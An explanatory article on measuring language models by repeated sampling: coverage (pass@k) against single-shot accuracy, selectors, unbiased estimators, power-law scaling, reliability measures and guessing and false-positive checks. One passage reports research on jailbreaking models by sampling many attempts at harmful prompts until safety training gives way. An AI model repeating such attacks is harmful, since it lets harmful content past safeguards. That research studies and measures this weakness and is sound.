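# When a correct answer appears among model outputs: what it shows and how to select it

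## Coverage, single-shot accuracy and selection

A large language model is a program that answers a question by generating text, and most products that use one show the user a single reply. That reply is partly a matter of chance. If the same model is asked the same question again, the wording changes, the reasoning often changes, and the final answer occasionally does too. A model that usually gets a hard question wrong may therefore still get it right at least once in ten or a hundred attempts. Researchers have measured this effect since at least 2019, first on computer programs and later on mathematics, science questions and long tasks that a model carries out with software tools. It raises the questions of what an occasional correct answer shows about the model and how someone without the answer key can identify it.

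### Replies as draws from a distribution

A model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model, a question and fixed settings together define a probability distribution over all possible replies. Sampling means drawing from that distribution. Temperature is the most important setting here. Raising it spreads the probability over more tokens, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the most likely ones.

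For many questions only the final answer counts. Solving an equation by factoring and solving it by the quadratic formula give different replies with the same answer. Adding up the probabilities of all replies with the same answer gives a much coarser distribution over answers. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 replies by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The typical problem had only about thirteen distinct answers, on a count that gives rare answers little weight (one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities). Programs cannot be grouped this way because two correct programs can differ in every line, so code has to be tested instead.

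### Two questions, worked through

Take a model and two invented questions. The probabilities in each column add up to one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answers | one at 0.35, nine at 0.05 each | seven at 0.10 each |
| Chance of a correct reply in ten samples | 89% | 97% |
| Most probable answer | wrong | correct |

The *success rate*, p, is the probability that one reply sampled from a given model under fixed settings answers a given question correctly. It is 0.20 for Question 1 and 0.30 for Question 2. *Single-shot accuracy*, also called pass@1, is the average success rate over the questions in a benchmark. It is 25% for this two-question benchmark.

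*Coverage*, or pass@k, is the share of questions with at least one correct reply among k samples. Ten independent replies to Question 1 are all wrong with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one correct reply is 89%. For Question 2 the chance is 97%, and averaging the two gives an expected coverage of 93% at ten samples. In general, expected coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the questions, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) states it. Estimating it from a limited number of samples takes some care, as the next section describes.

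The same model therefore has a single-shot accuracy of 25% and a coverage of 93% on the same questions. The two figures can also move in opposite directions. If further training produced a model that always answered Question 2 correctly and never Question 1, single-shot accuracy would double to 50% and coverage would drop from 93% to 50%.

The *pool* is the set of candidate replies from which one must be returned. A *selector* is any rule that returns one reply from the pool without access to the answer key. An *oracle* is an imagined chooser that always recognises a correct reply if the pool holds one, so its accuracy equals coverage. The *selection gap* is coverage minus a selector's accuracy on the same pools. The gap depends heavily on the selector, so the selector must be named. A selector that picks at random, for example, is right 25% of the time, the same as a single reply, which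 leaves a gap of 68 points.

A more sensible rule is to take a vote and return the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often. This works on Question 2. Seven replies in ten are wrong, but the errors are spread over seven different answers, so the correct one is still the most common. The vote fails on Question 1, where a pool of ten holds on average two correct replies and three and a half copies of the same mistake. Drawing more samples does not help, because with a hundred the pool almost certainly contains the correct answer but the vote returns the wrong one about 98 times in 100. Over the two questions, coverage climbs towards 100% while the vote's accuracy settles at 50%.

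Both kinds of question are common in real data. In the 500-problem set that Bay and Yearick analysed, coverage reached 88% over 256 samples, single-shot accuracy was about 27% and the vote levelled off at 45%. The model's success rate was above one half on only 20% of the problems. By subtraction, about 25% of the problems resembled Question 2, where the correct answer was the most common but fell short of a majority, and about 43% resembled Question 1, where the correct answer appeared but was outvoted. On the remaining 12%, no reply was correct. These shares come from a weak, one-billion-parameter model and will not carry over to a strong one.

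### From code generation to ten thousand samples

Coverage became a standard measure in code generation, where unit tests (small automatic checks of what a program does) determine whether a reply is correct. Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave it the form that later work adopted. The paper introduced Codex, a family of models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code, along with 164 new programming problems to test it. It reports the 12-billion-parameter version's success rates on three of these problems as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula above, the chance of at least one correct answer is 84% for the second problem with ten samples, but only 39% for the third with a hundred.

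In Chen and colleagues' main result, Codex-S, a variant of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem and an oracle with access to the unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. They also tried choosing the program with the highest average token log-probability, which requires no tests. This solved 44.5%, leaving a selection gap of 33 points below the oracle. They wanted a method that works without tests because a programmer using an autocomplete tool has written no tests yet and wants to see only one suggestion.

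They also found that the best temperature depends on the number of samples. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, probably because higher temperatures produce more varied programs. This is why the definition of the success rate includes "under fixed settings". If single-shot accuracy and coverage are measured at different temperatures, the samples come from different distributions, and the difference between the two figures reflects both the number of samples and the change in temperature.

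Three years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) increased the number of samples to 10,000 per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. The gains were large where a test could identify the successes. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%.

Mathematics word problems came with no such test, and on these, coverage rose much more than accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of a sample of competition problems with 100 replies each and 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by voting, with a reward model (a separate model that scores replies), and with a combination of the two. With the method that improved most over that range, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the selection gap widened from about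 42 points to 57. Much of the later work on selection is an attempt to close or explain that gap.

These were small models by current standards, so one might suspect that the gap has gone away. It has not, though it can be much narrower. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, drew pools of five programs from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The first program in the pool was correct 72.33% of the time and an oracle reached 84.07%. Between these two figures lay the selectors:

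| Selector | Accuracy | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Language model of another family or size | 74.31% | 9.76 points |
| Tests that a model wrote itself | 75.03% | 9.04 points |
| Language model of the same family | 75.83% | 8.24 points |
| Public tests supplied with the problem | 80.47% | 3.60 points |

A selector can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The same-family model chose a correct program in 199 pools where the first program was wrong, but chose a wrong one in 98 pools where the first was right. Selection can also add little when the replies mostly agree. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, all five replies agreed in 87.54% of the pools, and the oracle beat the first reply by only 3.03 points.

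All these bounds apply to selecting an answer from a fixed pool. A step that rewrites a reply can produce a correct answer that was not in the pool, so the original pool's coverage does not limit the result.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that letting the strongest models submit repeatedly raised their scores on all five benchmarks in its main suite. The benefit of parallel sampling depended strongly on the task and the budget.

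### What "available" can mean

If we conclude from numbers like these that the model had the knowledge all along, we could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A correct answer is *reachable* if the model produces it within a stated number of samples. The claim must include that number because, as Brown and colleagues point out, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage of that kind doesn't show that the model knows the subject. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) sort problems by whether a model solves them in its one direct reply, only in K further samples, or not at all. They treat these categories as observations from a finite number of samples, and a problem in the last group may still have a small positive success rate.

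Coverage is interesting mainly as a hint about what later models may solve reliably. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of a set of very hard mathematics problems in one run and 46% at least once over 32 runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, recommends the single-run figure for anyone who wants to use a model on such problems. It treats coverage as a sign of future performance, provided that lucky guesses are rare, as they are on this benchmark. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because a total score doesn't show whether the gains came from problems that GPT-5 had sometimes solved. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets coverage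 more strictly, as a description of repeated sampling from the current model that neither predicts nor bounds what training can achieve.

The answer may be *recognisable*, meaning that someone or something can tell it from the wrong ones when it appears. A reachable answer is not necessarily recognisable, even when correct replies are common. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this with a toy case. A model proposes one of M actions uniformly at random, all but one of them are sound, and a hidden fact decides which is the bad one. With M = 10 the success rate is 90%. The model's proposals are distributed the same way whatever the hidden fact is, so no number of them helps to find the bad action, and that information has to come from elsewhere. Recognisability also depends on who or what is checking, since a proof checker may accept in seconds a proof that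 its user could not judge in a year.

Or the model may give the answer *dependably*, so that a user can expect the first reply to be right. The natural measure of this is the chance that all k attempts succeed, usually written pass^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that acts through software) with a 70% success rate at rebooking flights. In three tries, it succeeds at least once about 97% of the time, but all three times only 34.3% of the time. For Question 1, the chance of three successes in three tries is 0.8%.

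In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 research-level problems twice, once through the web app and once in Epoch's own software. It solved six problems each time and eight different problems in total, so it solved only four both times.

Newer agents show the same gap between occasional and consistent success. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fall by a factor of two to three when an agent must succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. On one group of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% and every time on 31%. On another group of 18 tasks, both figures were zero because it failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra's two scores were also equal in one DMAIC-Bench task group, but above zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts both steady failure and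 steady success as outcome consistency, so a high consistency score has to be read alongside accuracy.

A user needs either a single dependable answer or a model that can produce a correct answer and a way to recognise it. Without a way to recognise it, the user of Question 1 is left with ten replies, about eight of them wrong. Even a perfect checker doesn't help if the model never produces a correct answer. Having both can be enough, and plainly is for an open mathematical problem, where one correct proof is all anyone needs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) works on this basis. It gives each model one official attempt at each of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, but within that attempt the model can keep trying until a proof checker accepts its proof or it runs out of its $300 or 72 hours.

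The flight-booking agent cannot make three attempts and keep the best, because each attempt changes somebody's ticket. Even where search is harmless, it costs money on every query, and Liu and colleagues note that many deployed systems answer with a single response.

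## Measuring coverage from repeated samples

The formula for coverage contains the success rate p, which nobody can observe. An evaluator sees only counts: n replies to a question, of which c are correct. The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k replies per question and note whether any of them is right. That gives the correct value on average, but each question contributes either a 0 or a 1, so the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore drew more replies than they needed (200 per problem, for k up to 100) and used all of them. For each question they calculated

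1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averaged over the questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain no correct one.

Suppose a model gives 2 correct replies in 20 and we want to estimate pass@5. If we pick five of the 20 without replacement, the first is wrong with probability 18/20, the second is then wrong with probability 17/19, and so on. All five are wrong with probability 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 = 0.553, so the estimate is 1 − 0.553 = 0.447. Chen and colleagues' code also multiplies term by term, because the binomial coefficients become too large to handle accurately.

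Using c/n as the success rate p in 1 − (1 − p)^k tends to underestimate coverage. Here it gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410. This calculation is equivalent to picking five of the collected replies with replacement, so the same wrong reply can be picked twice, whereas five new replies from the model would be five separate tries.

When p is exactly 0.1, the shortcut gives the true value, 0.410, for a batch with two correct replies out of 20. But the model gives no correct replies in about 12% of batches and four or more in about 13%. Over all batches the shortcut averages 0.378, while Chen and colleagues' estimate averages 0.410. The shortcut is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so underestimating p raises the apparent chance of failure more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues' estimate is unbiased because any five of the 20 replies are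 themselves five independent draws. Each such group is entirely wrong with probability (1 − p)^5, so the expected fraction of groups that are entirely wrong is also (1 − p)^5.

The shortcut's bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve just because n is larger. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k. A larger n also reduces noise. For a question with p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the pass@5 estimate is 0.49 with five replies and 0.23 with 20.

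The 2021 estimator is still used, for example in *AGPO* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models. But the number of samples behind published figures varies considerably. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that the developers of StarCoder, a code model, used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models they reached through a paid interface.

### Why the average success rate does not fix coverage

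If every question in a benchmark has a success rate of 0.1, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.651. If half the questions have a success rate of 0.2 and the other half have 0, single-shot accuracy is still 0.1, but pass@10 is only 0.446. More samples widen the difference, because coverage approaches 100% in the first benchmark and cannot exceed 50% in the second.

Bay and Yearick prove in general that, for a given average success rate, coverage is highest when all questions are equally hard, and spreading the success rates further apart can only lower it. This follows from the same convexity as before. Putting a benchmark's single-shot accuracy into 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore gives an upper bound on coverage, often a very loose one.

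Brown and colleagues' 2024 experiment measured coverage on five benchmarks: GSM8K and the harder MATH, which are both sets of mathematics word problems; MiniF2F-MATH, which has problems written for the Lean proof checker; CodeContests, which has programming contest problems; and SWE-bench Lite. Coverage, calculated with Chen and colleagues' estimator, rose steadily on all five as the number of samples grew. GPT-4o beat each of the three main models when all had one attempt, but with enough samples each of the three overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt result.

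Some of the largest relative gains came from very weak models. Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests rose more than 300-fold, from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had had a 0.02% success rate, coverage would have reached about 86%. Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%, but equal success rates across problems would have given practically 100%. In both cases, a minority of the problems must account for most of the correct replies.

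Brown and colleagues also compared costs on SWE-bench Lite. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. The prices and models are long out of date, but the comparison explains some of the early interest in coverage.

### Where the power law comes from

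Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows a power law in the number of samples k, log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, with a and b both negative. This law fitted most of their curves, though not that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. When coverage is high, minus its logarithm is close to the share of questions still unsolved, so this share shrinks roughly as a power of k. That is slower than the exponential decline on any single question, where the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p.

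Differences in difficulty can explain the slower curve. Suppose that success rates vary across questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). The smaller α is, the more questions lie close to zero. To find the share of questions unsolved after k samples, average (1 − p)^k over this distribution. The extra factor merely adds k to the exponent of (1 − p), so the result is

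unsolved share = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density add up to one. For large k this approaches Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · k^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The unsolved share therefore follows a power law with exponent α.

With α = 1 and β = 9, the average success rate is again 0.1, and the share of questions unsolved after k samples is exactly 9/(9 + k). Pass@10 is then 0.526, which lies between the two invented benchmarks above. After 100 samples, 8.3% of the questions remain unsolved, against 0.003% if they were all equally hard. The gap arises because k samples solve most questions with success rates well above 1/k but few with rates far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of questions with success rates under 1/k, which falls as k^(−α) in a Beta distribution.

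Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a Beta model to Brown and colleagues' curves and found a typical exponent of about 0.35. At that rate, about 45% of the previously unsolved questions remain unsolved after ten times as many samples. He added a factor for the highest coverage a model can reach, because a Beta distribution alone implies that coverage tends to 100%.

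Levi could also fit the curves by assuming that repeated attempts are correlated, so that each new attempt adds less. A coverage curve alone is not enough to tell whether correlation or unequal difficulty explains its shape. But Brown and colleagues drew each reply independently, and Bay and Yearick measure almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, so unequal difficulty is the better explanation.

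Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when a power law should appear in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They used the Pythia models' results on 128 MATH problems and attempts to jailbreak several commercial and open models (get past their safety training) with 159 harmful prompts. The curve was exponential for each problem or prompt, but mostly a power law when averaged over all of them.

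"How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?" proves that if the density of per-question success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as a power law in the number of samples, with exponent b. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B Instruct gave in to jailbreaks faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline in the average failure rate.

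### Predicting coverage beyond the samples drawn

The standard estimator works only for k up to n, the number of samples per question. Estimating coverage at 10,000 samples from 100 per question therefore requires extrapolation, which depends most on the very low success rates that are hardest to measure from so few samples. A hundred samples cannot distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, since both will usually produce no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues count how many questions fall into this unresolved range and fit a distribution that puts the same share of questions there. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a straight line to the coverage curve on logarithmic axes.

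Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why the straight line predicts coverage so badly. The points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and their errors differ in size. The true curve may not follow a power law, or may start to follow one only at values of k larger than those in the data. Extrapolated lines often predicted coverage above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues also found that Schaeffer and colleagues' fitting method, which sorts estimated success rates into bins, consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

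Their alternative fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each question. They also give each new attempt to the question with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. This puts more attempts on hard questions, because coverage at large k is almost the same whether an easy question has a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75.

They tested this on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful prompts, checking their predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts at each one. Their predictions were the closest across models and datasets. On the real data, they could not easily separate the benefit of the uneven sampling from that of the better fit. In simulations, uneven sampling helped a great deal when a benchmark had many easy questions and a few very hard ones.

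Such a forecast still depends on the shape of the distribution below the sampled range. Kazdan and colleagues note that the Beta distribution may not match a given benchmark, and their test data could not measure success rates below 1 in 10,000. Their method also requires independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to a model that revises its answer after seeing an error message.

### What zero successes show

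If a model fails a question 100 times in a row, its estimated success rate on that question is zero, but its true success rate, p, may be higher. If p is 0.01, 100 straight failures occur 37% of the time, and if p is 0.03, they occur 4.8% of the time. The 95% upper bound on p is 2.95%, the value at which (1 − p)^100 equals 0.05. After n straight failures, 3/n is a good approximation to this bound if n is reasonably large.

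A success rate just under that bound would matter in practice, because another 100 samples would have about a 95% chance of containing a correct reply. Such a question is therefore accurately described as "unsolved in 100 samples", not as "beyond the model".

Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tried on CodeContests scored zero, even with 10,000 samples per problem. They suspect this is because Pythia saw less code in training. For any one of those problems, the upper bound on the chance that a sample is correct is still about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300. A rate that low makes repeated sampling useless for most purposes, but it does not show that the models can't produce a correct program.

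### Separating rare from dependable success

At large k, a question that the model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts adds nearly as much to coverage as one it always answers correctly. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions whose success rate p is at least τ, an explicit *reliability threshold* for counting a question as solved. The two earlier example questions, with success rates of 0.20 and 0.30, both count as solved at τ = 0.2, but only the second does at τ = 0.3 and neither does at τ = 0.5.

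Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two imaginary models. On each question, Model A is right half the time. Model B always answers half the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| All three attempts correct | 12.5% | 50% |

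Model A has higher coverage than Model B at every k above one, but anyone who needs a dependable first answer would prefer Model B on the questions it can answer.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 all thresholds count equally, so the average equals single-shot accuracy. At k = 100 about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.03, so coverage at large k is a poor measure of reliability. In one of Dragoi and colleagues' tests, on probability problems with only 30 possible answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage with 8,192 samples, probably largely by guessing. Its Cover@τ fell quickly even at modest thresholds such as 0.2.

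The choice of threshold can also change which model ranks first. Dragoi and colleagues trained versions of the same Qwen model with different reinforcement-learning methods and tested them on integration problems. At τ = 0.2, the version trained with GRPO led the one trained with KL-Cov, with 66.0% of the problems against 62.0%. At τ = 0.8, the KL-Cov version led by 56.3% to 48.7%. On a second benchmark, KL-Cov led at both thresholds, so the ranking does not always reverse.

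Unlike pass@k, Cover@τ has no estimator that is unbiased at every p with a finite number of samples, because it depends on whether p is above a threshold. With 20 replies per question and τ = 0.2, a question whose true success rate is 0.15 will appear to meet the threshold 35% of the time. The measure needs many samples per question, especially if many questions have success rates near the threshold.

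Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, had earlier proposed a related measure, G-Pass@k, which does have an unbiased estimator. It is the chance that at least a share τ of k attempts succeeds. Take a question that a model answers correctly in 16 of 20 replies, and let k be 4:

| Requirement | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| At least one of four correct (pass@4) | 99.98% |
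| At least two of four (τ = 0.5) | 98.7% |
| At least three of four (τ = 0.75) | 83.8% |
| All four (τ = 1) | 37.6% |

Each figure is the fraction of all groups of four replies that contain enough correct ones. G-Pass@k becomes pass@k when τ is close to zero and the all-correct measure pass^k when τ is one. As k grows, G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ, except for questions exactly at the threshold.

Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times per question on a set of hard mathematics problems and set k to 16. When at least half of the 16 attempts had to be correct, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.9% and Mistral Large scored 39.4%. When all 16 had to be correct, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 31.0% and Mistral Large fell to 32.9%, which put Mistral Large slightly ahead. DeepSeek R1, the strongest model in the comparison, fell from 83.6% to 69.5%. These models are all old now, and the exact figures should not carry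 over to current ones.

Agents are now commonly tested on whether every attempt succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k to measure this and estimates it as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of k-attempt groups in which every attempt is correct. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by single-shot accuracy to measure robustness. Model A in the table above would score 0.25 on this ratio and Model B would score 1. But an agent that always completes the same one task in a hundred and always fails the rest would also score 1, so the ratio should be reported with the accuracy.

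### What to state with a coverage figure

A coverage figure should be reported with k, n, the temperature and any other sampling settings, because k determines what the figure means and n determines how precise it is. Some evaluators try several temperatures and report the best result, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-Neo, a model they used for comparison. That is reasonable if they say so, but it gives a higher number than fixing the temperature in advance. Some models don't let evaluators set the temperature, as Liu and colleagues found with OpenAI's o1 series.

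The token budget matters because a reply that reaches its length limit before giving an answer counts as a failure. It also affects comparisons between models, since generating the same number of samples rarely takes the same amount of computation. For a fixed amount of computation, Brown and colleagues got higher coverage on MATH from Llama-3-8B-Instruct than from the 70-billion-parameter version, because the smaller model could make more attempts. On CodeContests, the larger model was nearly always the better choice.

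When a model uses tools, "one attempt" also needs a definition. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues counted a whole session, in which the model could read and edit files over many turns, as one attempt. If information from one attempt is available in a later one, the attempts are not independent and the standard estimator does not apply.

Finally, readers need to know what the grader accepts. On MATH, Brown and colleagues counted any reply with the right final answer as correct. On MiniF2F-MATH, whose problems come from the same collection, the model had to write a complete proof that Lean accepted, so the same coverage on both would mean different things.

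## Ruling out lucky guesses and grading errors

A question counts toward coverage if even one reply is accepted, so rare flukes add up. A reply can pass the grader because the model guessed, because it reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, or because the grader made a mistake. If each reply has a 1% chance of passing in one of these ways, single-shot accuracy hardly changes, but there is a 63% chance that it happens at least once in 100 replies. Grading mistakes can also hide real successes, so correcting them sometimes raises coverage.

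### Guessing

Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@10 of about 94%, because the chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is 1 − 0.75^10. Subtracting this chance level from a model's score doesn't help much. A model with a pass@10 of 97% on 128 such questions leaves four unsolved, while guessing would leave about seven, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

A better test for multiple choice uses the success rate on each question. With four options and 100 replies per question, a model that guesses gets 33 or more right on fewer than 5% of the questions. The evaluator should shuffle the options before each reply, because otherwise a model that always picks the third option will seem to know the answer whenever the third option is correct. Even a success rate clearly above 25% may reflect only partial knowledge, since a model that can rule out one wrong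 option and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time.

Questions without answer options can be guessable too. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured how many questions guessing solves on two datasets of this kind. For each dataset, they took the k most common answers in the separate training set and submitted them to every test question without looking at it. A question counts as solved if its answer is among those k. For MATH, the ten most common answers, in order, are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10.

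On MATH, they reused Brown and colleagues' 128 problems and recorded replies from Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models. A list of 1,000 answers contains the correct answer to 73% of these problems. All eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list.

Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 attempts, but a list of 1,000 likely answers, the same for every problem, covers 16 percentage points more. The rise therefore may not show that the model has much hidden mathematical ability. On CodeContests, where nobody can list the likely answers in advance, the Pythia models' coverage stayed at zero.

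The list has an advantage in this comparison because its entries are all different, whereas a model sampled 1,000 times repeats itself and tries far fewer distinct answers. A model could therefore have lower coverage than the list and still do better than chance on each attempt, so lower coverage does not prove that the model is guessing. However, it also provides no evidence that the model is doing more than guessing.

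To compare the stronger models, Yona and colleagues calculated a normalised coverage,

(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage)

Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples. Even if it solved all of the 73% whose answers are on the list, it must also have solved at least (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 89%, of the rest, which guessing common answers cannot explain.

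Their second baseline takes a few replies from the model and fills the remaining attempts from the list. With ten model replies, it came close to full repeated sampling on MATH:

| Model and number of attempts | All attempts from the model | Ten from the model, the rest from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 100 | 93% | 90% |
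| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that a model either knows an answer or can do little better than informed guessing. The table mostly supports this view. But with 1,000 attempts, the mixture left 9% of the problems unsolved and the 70-billion-parameter model alone left 3%, so its later samples solved some problems that neither the list nor ten replies had solved.

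The second dataset, EntityQuestions, asks for facts about people, places and works, such as the position a footballer plays. Here the list contained the most common answers to the same type of question. Yona and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini Flash and two Gemma 2 models on 128 questions. At large k the list overtook all four models, and the mixture beat the list and the models.

The result depended on the type of question. One type had 52 distinct answers in the training set and another had 9,608. For Gemini Flash, the list did better than the model on the types with the fewest distinct answers and worse on those with the most.

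A list of common answers can also make a question seem harder to guess than it is. Yona and colleagues give the example "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" The answer, the giraffe, is rare in the training data, but anyone who went through the known land mammals would eventually reach it.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A baseline measures the score guessing could achieve on a whole benchmark, but someone has to read a particular reply to find out whether it was a guess.

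Yona and colleagues read ten of Pythia-12B's replies to MATH problems, all with correct final answers, and found invalid reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, the problem was to find how far a cyclist had ridden. The model derived the equation 10 = 4x and wrongly concluded from it that x = 5, but the correct answer was 5 miles.

Brown and colleagues had obtained a very different result from a stronger model on easier problems. They read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct replies to GSM8K, three per problem, and judged the reasoning valid in 96. All 30 replies were valid on problems where the model's success rate was above 75%. On problems where it was 10% or less, 11 of 15 replies were valid, one was invalid, and the other three were to a problem whose answer key was wrong. Even rare correct answers can therefore come from sound reasoning when a problem is within the model's range. Ten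 replies from Pythia-12B are a small sample, but the difference between its 90% invalid reasoning and Llama's 6% or so is too large to attribute to chance.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied the problem with up to 256 samples per question. They tested Llama 3 models and Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics, on problems from MATH, the AIME competition and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Human annotators checked the solutions step by step and rejected a solution with a correct final answer if it skipped an essential step, made a logical error such as an unjustified assumption, miscalculated, or misunderstood the problem or a concept. They were allowed to overlook slips that didn't affect the answer. In the EMNLP conference version, Wang and colleagues also accepted solutions in which the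 model corrected its own mistake.

Some of the errors are easy to miss. One problem asked for the second term in the continued fraction of the cube root of 2, which is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct calculated this sum as about 3.318. The correct value is about 3.847, but both numbers round down to 3, so its final answer was correct. In an AIME problem, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described seven steps, carried out none of them, and gave the right answer, 245.

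Such solutions turned up with every model, benchmark and sampling method, and drawing more samples did not get rid of them. They made up a larger share of the accepted solutions on harder benchmarks. On AIME, they were much more common with the general Llama models than with the Qwen math models, even when the Qwen model was far smaller. Wang and colleagues call this share of accepted solutions the "false positive rate", a term that more often refers to the share of wrong replies that a check accepts.

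When solutions were graded by their final answers alone, coverage (pass@N) was far higher than the accuracy of a reward model that chose the highest-scoring solution. The gap narrowed once the annotators removed invalid solutions from both, because coverage fell more than the reward model's accuracy. This is expected because a problem that the model solves only by accident still adds to coverage, while a selector is unlikely to choose the one accidental success. Part of the gap on such benchmarks therefore comes from accidental successes rather than poor selection.

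An evaluator could use a language model to read the solutions instead, but this needs testing first. Wang and colleagues compared three models with the human judgements on 453 solutions, and even GPT-4o did poorly. Later models may do better.

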